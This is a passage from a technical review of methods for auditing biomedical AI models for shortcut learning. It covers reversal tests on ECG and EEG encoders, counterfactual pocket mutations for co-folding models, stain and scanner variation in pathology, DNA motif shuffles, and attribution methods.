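If the embedding encodes only the hospital, the exposed head's AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.20. The hospital is unrelated to the disease in the control head's weighted training data, so this head gives everyone the same score and its AUROC stays at 0.50. The excess vulnerability *G* is (0.80 − 0.20) − (0.50 − 0.50) = 0.60. If the embedding also encoded the signs of disease in the lungs, and both heads used only those signs, each would have an AUROC of 0.80 throughout and *G* would be zero.

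The control head is necessary because reweighting can lower a head's performance even if the head has not learned the link. For example, sick patients in hospital A might have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Reversing the link gives more weight to the milder cases in hospital B, so both heads become less accurate. The subtraction removes the drop in accuracy that they share.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) also tests models on reversed data. Its tasks include detecting effusion when it correlates with the patient's sex in the training data. The models' reliance on this shortcut depended on how strong the correlation was. PhysioTRACE adds the control head and also tests a proposed remedy.

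### Removing the cue and checking the removal

If *G* is below a threshold set in advance, or its 95% interval includes zero, the audit stops with a verdict of no reliance. Otherwise the auditor looks for the part of the embedding that carries the cue, removes it and measures *G* again with the same two heads. This is the Intervene step:

*T*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*UU*ᵀ*W*(*h* − μ)

Read from the right, the formula first subtracts the average embedding μ, then uses *W* to rescale the result so that embeddings vary equally in every direction. *UU*ᵀ keeps only the part along the directions that carry the cue, and *W*⁺ converts that part back to the original scale. The formula then subtracts it from the original embedding. In the previous section's two-number embedding, where the first number was +10 or −10 depending on the hospital, this would set the first number to zero for everyone and leave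 the tumour number unchanged.

The auditor has to find the directions *U* from the training data. If every record exists in several versions that differ only in how they were recorded, the auditor can compare those versions, because biology cannot explain their differences. Without such versions, the auditor first subtracts from each embedding the average for its diagnosis, then trains a linear probe to recognise the device from what remains. As in G-AUDIT, this keeps the probe from recognising the device by the disease.

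Verify then checks the removal against two conditions. First, it must reduce *G* more than removing the same number of random directions does, in every random trial. Second, it must preserve ordinary performance, meaning that the lower 95% bound on the change in AUROC stays within the loss the auditor declared acceptable beforehand. The verdict is reliance with a certified remedy if both conditions hold, and reliance with no certified remedy otherwise.

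An experiment by Rahbar shows why a removal needs both checks. Rahbar removed the directions that identify the centre from all five stages of a brain-scan encoder. The overlap between the model's outlines of brain structures and the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Removing equally many random directions left the overlap at 0.83, so the damage came from the particular directions removed, which evidently carried information about anatomy as well as the centre.

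The comparison with random directions is the easier condition to satisfy. In one EEG encoder, *G* was 0.228, and removing two random directions out of 96 left it between 0.221 and 0.231. Removing almost any direction with a real connection to the cue would have a larger effect. The limit on lost performance is harder to meet and led to the only refusal among the five audits.

### A shortcut planted in brain recordings

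An EEG measures voltage relative to a reference, such as one electrode or the average of all of them. Software can convert a recording from one reference to another, which changes the signal without changing anything about the patient. Mussabayeva and colleagues used this to plant a shortcut in NMT, a clinical EEG collection. They converted every recording to three references and trained the exposed head on data in which one reference accounted for 60% of the abnormal recordings instead of a third. They repeated this for each reference.

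They tested two kinds of encoder and trained each five times. One was trained only to recognise abnormal recordings, and the other was also trained to reconstruct the signal. The table gives the average AUROC on 185 held-out recordings.

| Encoder training | Head | Aligned | Independent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Exposed | 0.825 | 0.732 | 0.628 |
| Task only | Control | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
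| Task and reconstruction | Exposed | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.611 |
| Task and reconstruction | Control | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 |

The exposed heads score higher than the control heads as long as the link holds, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them higher. Reversing the link lowers their AUROC by about 0.20 with the first kind of encoder and 0.22 with the second, but does not lower the control heads' AUROC.

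For example, an exposed head gave one normal recording a 76% probability of being abnormal when the reference was the average of all electrodes, but 14% and 19% with the other two references. The control head gave the three versions probabilities between 32% and 36%.

Removing two directions from the embedding made the exposed heads match the control heads under all three weightings. For the encoders with reconstruction, a new probe then identified the reference 36% of the time, down from 92% and close to the 33% expected by chance. AUROC changed by no more than 0.002, both for heads trained and tested on a single reference and for heads tested on a reference they had not seen. The planted cue therefore contributed nothing to ordinary performance and was not detectable from the transfer scores.

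This experiment shows that the audit finds a shortcut known to be present. Because the researchers created the link themselves, it does not show that EEG models in use rely on the reference.

### Device and diagnosis in real heart recordings

For a test on natural data, the team used 8,888 ECGs from 7,237 patients, recorded with two devices at one PTB-XL site. Of the recordings from one device, 82% were normal, compared with 29% from the other. The team trained the exposed head without changing this imbalance. The threshold for *G* and the largest acceptable loss of AUROC were both 0.01. The table lists all five audits, including the two on EEGs, where the largest acceptable loss was 0.02.

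| Audit | *G* before | *G* after removal | Change in ordinary AUROC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, task only | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 | Reliance, remedy certified |
| EEG, task and reconstruction | 0.225 | 0.001 | +0.001 | Reliance, remedy certified |
| ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Reliance, remedy certified |
| ECGFounder, weakly linked devices | 0.00007 | – | – | No reliance |
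| CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Reliance, remedy refused |

For ECGFounder, removing one direction eliminated 91% of the excess vulnerability with an acceptable loss of performance. For CLEF-Small, another ECG foundation model, the removal eliminated 63% and outperformed all 100 random removals, but it lowered AUROC by 0.039. It also overcorrected, as the exposed head then did better with the link reversed (0.847) than with it intact (0.805). The direction that identified the device evidently also contained information about disease.

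The weakly linked devices come from a different site, where the odds ratio between device and diagnosis is 1.04, compared with about 11 for the main pair. (An odds ratio of 1 means no link.) The researchers tested the head trained on data from these devices with a reversal as strong as the one for the main pair and found almost no excess vulnerability. Even with the same encoder, reliance on the device depends on the head and the data it learned from, so a developer cannot certify an encoder once and assume that every later head will be safe.

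An auditor who chose whichever of the two ECG encoders made the device harder to decode would have made the worse choice for this task. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe recognised the device with an AUROC of 0.90 from CLEF-Small's embedding and 0.96 from ECGFounder's, yet the head on CLEF-Small was more than twice as vulnerable.

The devices also differ in when they were used and which patients they recorded, and these heads probably rely on those differences rather than on the hardware itself. A head that received only age, sex and the year of recording had an excess vulnerability of 0.061, higher than ECGFounder's. When the team limited the audit to recordings from 1990 to 1999, ECGFounder's excess vulnerability fell to 0.014. On the 3,147 ECGs with human-validated labels, it was 0.002, and CLEF-Small's was 0.006. Both of these values are below the threshold for reliance,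 though one combination of device and diagnosis had as few as seven of these ECGs in a test set. The positive ECG verdicts are therefore less secure than the EEG ones, and they apply to everything that differed between the two devices' patients.

Subtracting the control head's loss can also make a head look safer than it will be in use. ECGFounder's exposed head fell from 0.943 to 0.878 when the link was reversed, a loss of 0.065, but its control head also lost 0.041. The difference, 0.024, measures what the exposed head gained from the link in its training data. A hospital that expects a different mix of patients would see the whole loss, so an audit report should give both the whole loss and the difference.

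### Shortcut testing by retraining the encoder

Brown and colleagues' method, shortcut testing (ShorT), changes how strongly the encoder records an attribute instead of changing the test data. They applied it mainly to age, which is harder to judge than a device because it is often really connected to disease. They count an effect of age as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

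The procedure for effusion on chest X-rays was:

1. Add a second head that predicts age, and train it together with the encoder and the effusion head.
2. Multiply the correction that the age head sends back to the encoder by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the encoder record age more strongly, a negative one makes it discard age, and zero gives the ordinary model.
3. Repeat for 25 factors with five training runs each, which gives 125 models.
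4. Freeze each encoder and measure how accurately a linear predictor can estimate age from it. The possible range ran from an average error of 6.4 years, for a network trained only on age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the mean.
5. Measure unfairness as the extent to which the rates of detected cases and false alarms change with age.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between the age error and the unfairness.

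A negative correlation means that models which recorded age less accurately were fairer, which points to a shortcut.

| Task and training data | Age difference in training | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Patients with effusion 3.1 years older | −0.224 (*p* = 0.016) | Shortcut |
| Effusion, difference enlarged | 11.2 years older | −0.668 (*p* < 0.001) | Shortcut |
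| Effusion, difference removed | About the same age | 0.116 (*p* = 0.22) | None found |
| Acne, skin photographs | Patients with acne 18.6 years younger | −0.177 (*p* = 0.075) | None found |

In the acne task, the difference in age was large, the models encoded age strongly, and their performance varied by up to 53% per decade, but making them encode age less strongly did not reliably make them fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the labels may be less accurate for them. This is plausible, but the correlation for acne is close to the one for the original effusion data, even though the two results fall on opposite sides of the usual 5% significance threshold, so the acne result is only weak evidence that there was no shortcut.

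Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, object that methods like this detect shortcuts but give little information that helps reduce them. However, the method leaves the auditor with 125 alternative models. When Brown and colleagues tested whether the diagnosis of an enlarged heart relied on race, they found a shortcut, and some of the retrained models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

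ShorT tests whether a training method tends to make models unfair through their use of an attribute. It doesn't measure the shortcut's strength, and it reveals little about any one finished model. It also requires retraining the encoder many times, which is rarely practical for a large foundation model. PhysioTRACE tests a particular head on a frozen encoder and measures the loss in AUROC, but its result doesn't show whether the head's use of a cue is legitimate. Even if age were legitimate evidence, a head that used it sensibly would lose accuracy when the auditor reversed the link between age and the disease. PhysioTRACE therefore suits cues that the auditor has already judged illegitimate, such as the device, while ShorT suits attributes like age whose use may be partly justified.

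### What the reversal test requires

The auditor needs a record of where every sample came from, and each source has to include every diagnosis. The COVID-19 datasets that took all their positive images from one source fail this condition. They contain no healthy patients from that source, and reweighting the samples cannot make up for their absence. Determining whether a model trained on these datasets uses the source therefore requires new data.

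Even when no combination is empty, rare ones can make the result less precise. In the two-hospital example, the reversed test gives 400 patients a weight of 4 and the other 1,600 a weight of 0.25. The standard formula for effective sample size is (Σω)² / Σω², where ω is each patient's weight. Here it gives about 615, so the result is about as precise as one from 615 equally weighted patients. In the main ECG audit, every combination had at least 83 recordings in each test set. The auditor should check the count for each combination before running the test and report the counts with the result.

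PhysioTRACE has so far tested only linear classification heads on frozen encoders. Its results may not hold if a developer fine-tunes the encoder or uses a more complex head. The removal is also linear, and it deliberately leaves some of the cue behind. After the certified removal from ECGFounder, a new probe still distinguished devices within each diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.59. A head trained later might rely on what remains.

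The test also examines one cue at a time, but recorded cues usually overlap, as device, year and age did in the ECGs. Rane and colleagues' ICON method can help decide which cues to test. It divides the variation in a network's internal activity among all the listed cues and the diagnosis at once, and assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. This reduces false alarms from cues that merely correlate with the one the network uses, though it can pick the wrong one of two closely related cues.

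Rane and colleagues used ICON to measure how much each of 30 cues explained the output of a model that identifies binge drinkers from brain scans. The patient's sex explained more than any other cue. They then retrained the model on a subset of people in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost most of its small advantage over chance, though some of the loss may come from having fewer people to train on.

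ICON is purely observational, so Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with a targeted test. ICON also measures how much of the variation in a model's output the listed cues leave unexplained. For a model that estimates age from brain scans, 30 cues and the person's true age left about 22% unexplained. A share that large can mean that the list is missing a cue, or that the output depends on the listed cues in a way a linear method cannot capture.

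## Changing the biology in the input and watching the output

Reversing the link between a cue and the label requires a whole dataset, but an auditor can also test a model by editing a single input. In a counterfactual edit, the auditor changes one aspect of the input, keeps the rest fixed, and checks whether the answer changes in the way known beforehand to be correct. Blocking the pocket where a drug binds should stop the model from placing the drug there, whereas staining the same tumour in another laboratory should not change the diagnosis. Edits can therefore test both whether a model uses the evidence it should and whether it relies on suspect cues.

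| | The answer changes | The answer stays |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to something that should matter | The model uses this evidence, or it reacts to any disturbance | The model does not use this evidence, or the edit was too weak |
| Edit to something that should not matter | The model relies on the edited cue, or the edit damaged something else | No reliance on this cue found, at this strength of edit |

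Each result can be interpreted in two ways, so the auditor needs to test the same inputs with both edits that change the finding and edits that preserve it. When Lotfinia and colleagues swapped chest X-rays, one model changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. Testing only opposite-label swaps would have made that model look slightly responsive to the finding.

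### Destroying the binding pocket

The accuracy of co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 follows similarity to their training data, as Škrinjar and colleagues showed. A model could place a ligand correctly because it has learned how atoms attract and repel each other, or because it recognises the protein and knows where ligands usually sit in it. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried to separate these explanations by destroying the pocket. They selected every amino acid whose side chain came within 3.5 ångströms of the ligand and replaced them all at once, in three ways:

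- With glycine, which has almost no side chain. This removes most of what holds the ligand in place.
- With phenylalanine, whose bulky ring fills the space.
- With an amino acid of very different size and polarity, such as tryptophan for aspartate.

For the last of these, they used the Miyata distance, √[(Δ*p*/σ*ₚ*)² + (Δ*v*/σ*ᵥ*)²], where Δ*p* and Δ*v* are the differences in polarity and volume between two amino acids, and σ*ₚ* and σ*ᵥ* are the standard deviations of those differences.

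They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on the enzyme CDK2 with ATP, replacing 11 amino acids. Positively charged amino acids normally anchor the negatively charged ATP. They also ran physics simulations to find out how the replacements should affect binding. These simulations push ATP in and out of the pocket and estimate the probability that it is bound.

| CDK2 pocket | Probability bound, simulation | Predictions of the four models |
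|---|---|---|
| Unmutated | 0.61 | ATP in the pocket |
| All glycine | 0.42 | Same binding mode in all four |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | ATP wholly inside the pocket in two models, and still drawn towards it in the others |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | ATP in the original pocket, in much the same pose |

Several of the predictions contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The glycine row is weak evidence against the models, because the simulations suggest that ATP would often still bind. ATP keeps several contacts with the protein's backbone, and nothing blocks it from entering the binding site. The other two edits are much more damaging to binding.

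Because CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, the team repeated the test on the enzyme MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a structure none of the models had trained on. Three models again kept the ligand close to its original pose after every edit. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had misplaced the ligand before any edits, so its response to them is uninformative.

Masters and colleagues then applied the three edits to the 285 complexes of CASF-2016, using only AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its true position in 78% of the unmutated complexes and in 42% to 52% of the mutated ones, depending on the edit. AlphaFold 3 therefore kept more than half of the poses it had originally got right, which means it responded to the edits far less often than it should have. The team found no link between how many training examples a protein had and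 how strongly the predictions responded, which counts against the simplest version of the memorisation account.

The models responded better when Masters and colleagues edited the ligand. In one series, they added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, and they called this the expected response. But in their own simulations, the probability of binding was 0.81 with one methyl group and 0.06 with two, so the three models that barely moved the glucose at the first step were closer to the simulated result. With more methyl groups, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved it out, and Boltz-1 was the slowest to respond. In another series, they replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positively charged groups. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1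 partly displaced the most highly charged version, while the other two models hardly moved it.

The University of Basel's press article, *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025), is less careful. In it, Markus Lill concludes that even the most advanced models do not really understand why a drug binds and only recognise familiar patterns. The article also reports that changes to the ligands did not affect the models' predictions, but the glucose and ATP results contradict this.

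### The reviewers' objections

The peer review file published by Nature Communications contains several objections to the study, and most of them apply to counterfactual edits in general.

One reviewer found the result unsurprising because developers built these models for proteins and ligands that bind. A co-folding model has to output a pose even when the ligand doesn't bind. Masters and colleagues point out that it could still place the ligand elsewhere on the protein's surface. However, its training data contain few examples of ligands with no good binding site.

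Another reviewer noted that confidence was above 90 for the unmutated case studies and below 90 after the edits, so a careful user would have distrusted the side chains and the ligand. The team replied that even without mutations, fewer than 5% of the CASF complexes reached a mean ligand confidence of 90, although about 80% of the unmutated predictions were correct. A threshold of 90 would therefore discard nearly all predictions. A lower threshold would not have caught the problem either, because the share of poses that remained after mutation in the CASF test was largely independent of confidence.

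The same reviewer brought up the evolutionary input. Most co-folding models receive an alignment of related natural proteins along with the sequence. Replacing a few amino acids hardly changes which relatives the search finds, so much of the model's input stays the same after the edit. In their discussion, Masters and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the failures, but they also reply to the reviewer that Chai-1 does not use the alignments and failed in the same way.

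No experiment has shown that the mutated proteins fail to bind. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on simulations, which cover only a few systems. They also tried physics-based checks that needed less computation on the predicted structures, with poor results. One standard energy estimate rated the phenylalanine-filled pocket a better binder than the original (−236 against −194 kilojoules per mole), and a conventional docking program put ATP back within 2.3 ångströms of its usual position. These checks started from structures in which a co-folding model had already made room for the ligand, but they still show that quick physics-based scoring can fail this test too.

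A related worry is that the edited proteins are unlike anything in nature. Masters and colleagues call their own substitutions unrealistic. A protein with 11 phenylalanines in its pocket might not fold. AlphaFold 3 predicts that 95% of the mutated CASF proteins keep their shape, but that is not independent evidence that they would. A model's errors on such proteins show that it does not calculate the forces between atoms reliably, but they are a poor guide to how often it will be wrong about a natural variant.

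### Mutations that occur in patients

Real mutations with measured effects avoid both problems. *BoltzOmics* (Ngo, Carraway and colleagues, 2026) applied Boltz-2 to variants of four proteins that matter for drug safety or cancer treatment. Boltz-2 predicts a drug's potency as well as its pose. Predicted and measured potencies correlated at up to 0.76 for the normal proteins and up to 0.60 for the mutated ones.

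The auditor should compare the predicted change in potency with the measured change, because a correlation across drugs does not show that the model responded to the mutation. Suppose three drugs have potencies of 5, 6 and 7 on a logarithmic scale against the normal protein, and 4, 5 and 6 against a mutant. If a model ignores the mutation and predicts 5, 6 and 7 both times, its predictions correlate perfectly with the measurements for each protein but miss a tenfold loss of potency in every drug.

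*Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* tested the model on a panel of kinases, a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs target. The shifts in drug binding that Boltz-2 predicted for resistance mutations largely agreed with experiment. Its overall correlation with measured potency was about 0.81, compared with 0.53 for a baseline that used only each drug's average potency. It underestimated the potency of strong binders and overestimated that of weak ones. Kinase inhibitors are among the best-studied drugs, so Boltz-2's training data may include some of these measurements.

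Predicting changes in a protein's shape is harder. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 predicted how much a single mutation deforms a protein with limited accuracy, particularly when the true deformation was large. The insensitivity that Masters and colleagues found therefore also occurs with less extreme edits.

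### 551 new ligands for a viral protein

The results look very different when researchers use the models on real ligands. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared three co-folding models with DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program. The team had determined the structures of 551 ligands (557 in the study's first version) bound to Mac1, the part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein mentioned earlier. They kept the structures unpublished, so no model could have trained on them, and 489 were clear enough to score.

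| Method | Ligand in the right part of the site | Ligand within 2 ångströms of its true pose |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 92% | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | 90% | about 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 91% | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 | 80% | 40% |

The docking program used a single experimental structure of Mac1. A reviewer pointed out that a different structure could have changed its score, but a 30-point lead is large.

Success hardly depended on how similar a ligand was to the nearest Mac1 ligand published before the cut-off. AlphaFold 3 placed some quite dissimilar ones to within 1 ångström. In Runs N' Poses, success fell steadily as similarity fell, but similarity there also covers the pocket and the pose. The Mac1 pocket was always familiar, because up to 326 of the team's earlier ligands were in public databases before the cut-offs. Most of the new ligands also belong to a few chemical families. The study therefore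 shows that co-folding can place new ligands in a well-studied pocket, but it didn't test an unfamiliar pocket.

Similarity to the training data mattered more in a study of virtual screening. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that Boltz-2 ranked binders above non-binders better when the binders resembled compounds in ChEMBL, a major part of its training data.

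Kim and colleagues also found a sign of the weakness that the pocket edits exposed. Some ligands change the shape of Mac1 when they bind. AlphaFold 3 predicted the right shape for only 4 of 19 structures with a twisted backbone and for none of the 20 with an opened loop, but it still tended to place the ligand correctly. In their replies to the preprint's reviewers, the researchers call this somewhat unsettling. They suggest that the models rely on recurring contacts, such as those where the adenine-like part of many Mac1 ligands sits, and do not model the physics of the whole complex.

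### Failing one test and passing the other

All the Mac1 ligands bind in the same site, so a model only has to predict how each one sits there. It can do this by recognising the pocket and the parts of a ligand that usually anchor it. Recognition is an efficient rule when the pocket is intact, but it gave the wrong answer on the proteins that Masters and colleagues edited to break the link between a protein's identity and its ability to bind.

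Placing every ligand in the usual pocket is more useful when most of the molecules bind. Suppose a model does this and gets the pose right for 70% of true binders. For a chemist improving a known series in which all 100 molecules bind, 70 poses are right. In a screen of 1,000 molecules of which 100 bind, 70 poses are right, 30 are wrong, and 900 describe complexes that don't exist. Kim and colleagues tested screening on three other proteins, using molecules that laboratories had already assayed. AlphaFold 3's confidence was little better than guessing at separating binders from non-binders, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.61. Docking scores reached 0.71 to 0.79, though docking had an advantage because it had been used to choose the molecules.

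One reviewer proposed a further control for the potency predictions, pairing each ligand with an unrelated protein or a few random amino acids. Kim and colleagues declined because they saw no relevance to drug discovery. The control would be well worth running in an audit. If the predicted potencies stayed much the same, they would depend mostly on the ligand.

The models have probably learned some physics as well. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) introduces a way to sample even the rare structures Boltz-2 can generate and to estimate how probable the model makes each one. The sampled proteins changed shape in physically reasonable ways, but Boltz-2 favoured shapes close to the crystal structures near its training data. Hasyim concludes that it has both learned physics and memorised structures. A chemist can reasonably use such a model to suggest poses in a familiar pocket,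 but should not rely on it to decide whether a molecule binds or whether a mutation stops it from binding.

### Staining and scanning the same tissue again

For microscope slides, the most useful edits are those that should not change the model's output. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) took one tumour block for each of 14 types of soft tissue tumour and lookalikes, cut serial sections, and sent one section from each block to each of 30 British hospitals for routine staining. They scanned the returned slides on three scanners, which produced 1,243 usable images. Each section is only 4 thousandths of a millimetre thick, so neighbouring sections contain nearly the same tissue, and the three scans of one slide show exactly the same tissue.

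The colours of the images clustered mainly by scanner, not by the hospital that stained them. In the embeddings of UNI-v2, which encodes small patches, each tumour type split into three groups, one per scanner. The embeddings of TITAN, which encodes whole slides, showed little of this split. Neither model's embeddings grouped by staining hospital.

The best models lost 6% to 10% in accuracy on slides stained at many hospitals. This is the accuracy figure readers are most likely to take from the study, but it does not come from the images described above. The slides came from different patients, whose tumours may have been harder to diagnose, so staining is only one possible cause of the loss.

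Chai and colleagues isolated the scanner's effect in a cleaner experiment. They scanned eight slides per tumour type on all three machines, trained a separate classifier on each machine's scans, and tested all the classifiers on the same images from the Aperio scanner. When the training scans came from another machine, accuracy dropped noticeably with CONCH, Virchow and PRISM as encoders. It stayed high with TITAN and UNI-v2, even though UNI-v2's embeddings visibly encode the scanner.

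Re-staining real tissue is slow, so Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, simulate it. Most slides carry two dyes, blue-purple haematoxylin and pink eosin. For each pixel, the method calculates the optical density, OD = −log(*I* / *I*₀), where *I* is the recorded brightness and *I*₀ the brightness of clear glass, and splits it into contributions from the dyes:

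OD ≈ *i*_H *s*_H + *i*_E *s*_E + remainder

*s* is the colour of each dye and *i* is its amount. The software replaces the slide's typical colours or amounts with those of a reference slide, then rebuilds the image without changing the shapes of the cells. For example, if haematoxylin is the only dye in a pixel that lets through 50% of the light, doubling its amount reduces that to 25%.

The team applied four such edits to slides from 738 patients with colorectal cancer and ran 306 models that detect microsatellite instability.

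| Simulated stain | Median change in AUROC | Largest fall for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Paler | −0.005 | −0.045 |
| Stronger | +0.001 | −0.044 |
| Dye colours more distinct | −0.001 | −0.032 |
| Dye colours more alike | −0.006 | −0.078 |

The typical model was hardly affected, but the gap between a model's best and worst AUROC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. Models with a higher AUROC on the original slides were only slightly more stable (correlation −0.28 between AUROC and the gap), so a developer cannot find the stable models by choosing the most accurate ones. Models built on Virchow2 were less stable than those built on UNI2-h, although Virchow2 had the better robustness index in the comparison by de Jong and colleagues.

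Every version of the test uses the same patients, so much of the sampling error cancels out. For the best UNI2-h models, the 95% interval for the gap was typically about 0.02 wide, compared with about 0.07 for the AUROC of the best of them. The method does not simulate differences in tissue thickness, fixation or focus. AUROC also doesn't detect a shift that changes all patients' scores equally. If a paler stain lowered every score by 0.2, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but patients just above the threshold for further testing would drop below it.

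### Letting a generator choose the edit

These edits all require someone to think of a cue first, but generated counterfactual images can reveal cues that nobody suspected. An auditor trains a generative network to alter a real image until a classifier changes its prediction, while keeping it realistic and as close to the original as possible. Physicians then compare the two versions and describe what changed.

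In a 2023 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Alex DeGrave, Roxana Daneshjou, Su-In Lee and colleagues used this approach on five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Dermatologists examined the pairs of images and found some differences that they would use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion. Other differences were undesirable, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. In their earlier COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues had also trained generative networks to make negative chest X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, to expose differences between the two image sources.

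Dermatologists need to review the generated edits because the correct effect of an edit is not known in advance. If the generator darkens a mole and makes its border ragged, the new image may really look like melanoma, and the classifier should change its output. Generators also tend to change several things at once, so once the dermatologists have named a suspicious difference, the auditor should make that change alone. For example, colour balance is easy to adjust in ordinary photographs, and the adjustment should not affect the diagnosis. The audit can also miss cues that the generator draws badly, such as fine hairs or small print, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a classifier is sound.

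### Inserting and shuffling DNA motifs

Models of regulatory DNA predict how active a stretch of the genome is in a given type of cell. Much of that activity depends on motifs, short sequences that particular proteins bind to. For example, a group of proteins called AP-1 binds to TGACTCA. An auditor can insert a motif into many neutral sequences and average the change in the prediction. Inserting TGACTCA should raise the predicted activity in a cell type where AP-1 is active.

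The control is a dinucleotide shuffle of the motif, which rearranges the letters but keeps the count of every pair of neighbouring letters. An ordinary shuffle could change those counts, which a model can use as a shortcut. For example, C followed by G is rare in most of the human genome but common near the start of many genes, so a model could recognise active regions by counting CG pairs. TGACTCA can become TCTGACA, which has the same six pairs (TG, GA, AC, CT, TC and CA) but is no longer an AP-1 site. If the real motif raises the prediction and the shuffled copies don't, the model is responding to more than letter and pair counts. Auditors should use several shuffles where the sequence allows it, because any one may happen to create a site for another protein.

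Shuffling an entire active region in the same way destroys its motifs, so the predicted activity should fall. If it stays high, the model is probably relying on sequence composition. *DART-Eval*, a 2024 benchmark from Anshul Kundaje's group at Stanford, uses both designs to test DNA language models.

In some leukaemia patients, a short insertion near the gene TAL1 creates a binding site for the protein MYB, which switches the gene on. A model given this insertion should therefore predict higher TAL1 activity. Žiga Avsec and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their DNA model AlphaGenome (*Nature*, 2026) these insertions and random ones of the same length. It predicted a larger rise in TAL1 activity for the cancer-causing insertions, so it was not responding to length alone. Shuffled copies of the real insertions would be a stricter control, since they would also rule out a response to base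 composition alone.

### Designing an edit

The correct effect has to come from outside the model, preferably from a measurement. The edit also needs a control that disturbs the input about as much but should have a different effect on the answer. These pairs would suit four common kinds of data:

| Data | Edit that should change the answer | Matched control that should not | Source of the correct answer |
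|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and ligand | A mutation that abolishes binding | A mutation in the same pocket that leaves binding intact | Laboratory binding measurements |
| Tissue slide | Replace the tumour with normal tissue from the same slide | Replace an equal area of normal tissue with other normal tissue | A pathologist's outline of the tumour |
| Chest X-ray | Erase the only nodule | Retouch an equal area of healthy lung | A radiologist's reading of both versions |
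| Regulatory DNA | Break a motif | Change as many letters beside it | Measured activity of both sequences |

The pocket study lacked such a control. Replacing 11 amino acids far from the pocket would have shown how much the ligand moves after any large change to the sequence. With a control, the auditor can subtract the effect of edits that should not matter. If the answer changes after 60% of the edits that should matter and 50% of those that should not, only the 10-point difference is specific to the biology.

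The auditor should score only inputs that the model got right before the edit, and report how many there were. The auditor should also check that the edit reaches the whole input. For example, if a co-folding model receives the same alignment of related proteins before and after a mutation, a second run without the alignment shows whether the alignment is keeping the predicted ligand in the same place.

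Realistic edits often make weak tests, because natural mutations tend to have small effects and few have been measured. The auditor can instead use a graded series, starting with a single measured mutation and adding more until binding should be impossible, as Masters and colleagues did by adding methyl groups to glucose. If the model already fails on the measured mutation, the failure isn't caused by the artificial proteins later in the series. If it fails only near the end of the series, the result shows a limit on where the model can be used but is little evidence about its errors on ordinary proteins.

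## Reading the model's internal features

Most of the tests so far need someone to name a suspect cue first. Even ICON, which covered 30 cues at once, left about 22% of one brain-age model's output unexplained. Inspecting a model's internals can suggest cues that nobody listed. The auditor finds the parts of the input or the embedding that most affect a prediction, works out what they represent, and decides whether the model should be allowed to use them.

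### Four methods and their assumptions

An attribution map scores each part of an input for its contribution to one prediction. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. In a linear model whose output is the sum of *wᵢxᵢ*, multiplying each gradient *wᵢ* by its input *xᵢ* gives that input's exact contribution. Neural networks are not linear, so the method relies on the effect of a tiny change to indicate the effect of a large one. This fails when evidence is redundant. Suppose the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂ but cannot exceed 1, and both inputs are 1. Changing either input slightly does not change the output, so both score zero, even though they are the only inputs that determine it.

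Other methods are designed to avoid this. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through the layers. To see which method suits a model, an auditor can alter the inputs in order of their attributions, highest first, and compare the result with altering them lowest first. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ran this check on a scale where random attributions score about 0. On a version of Cell2Sentence, a language model that receives a cell as a list of gene names, integrated gradients scored 1.2, about the same as LRP. On scGPT, LRP scored about 5, but integrated gradients scored −1.6, which is worse than random.

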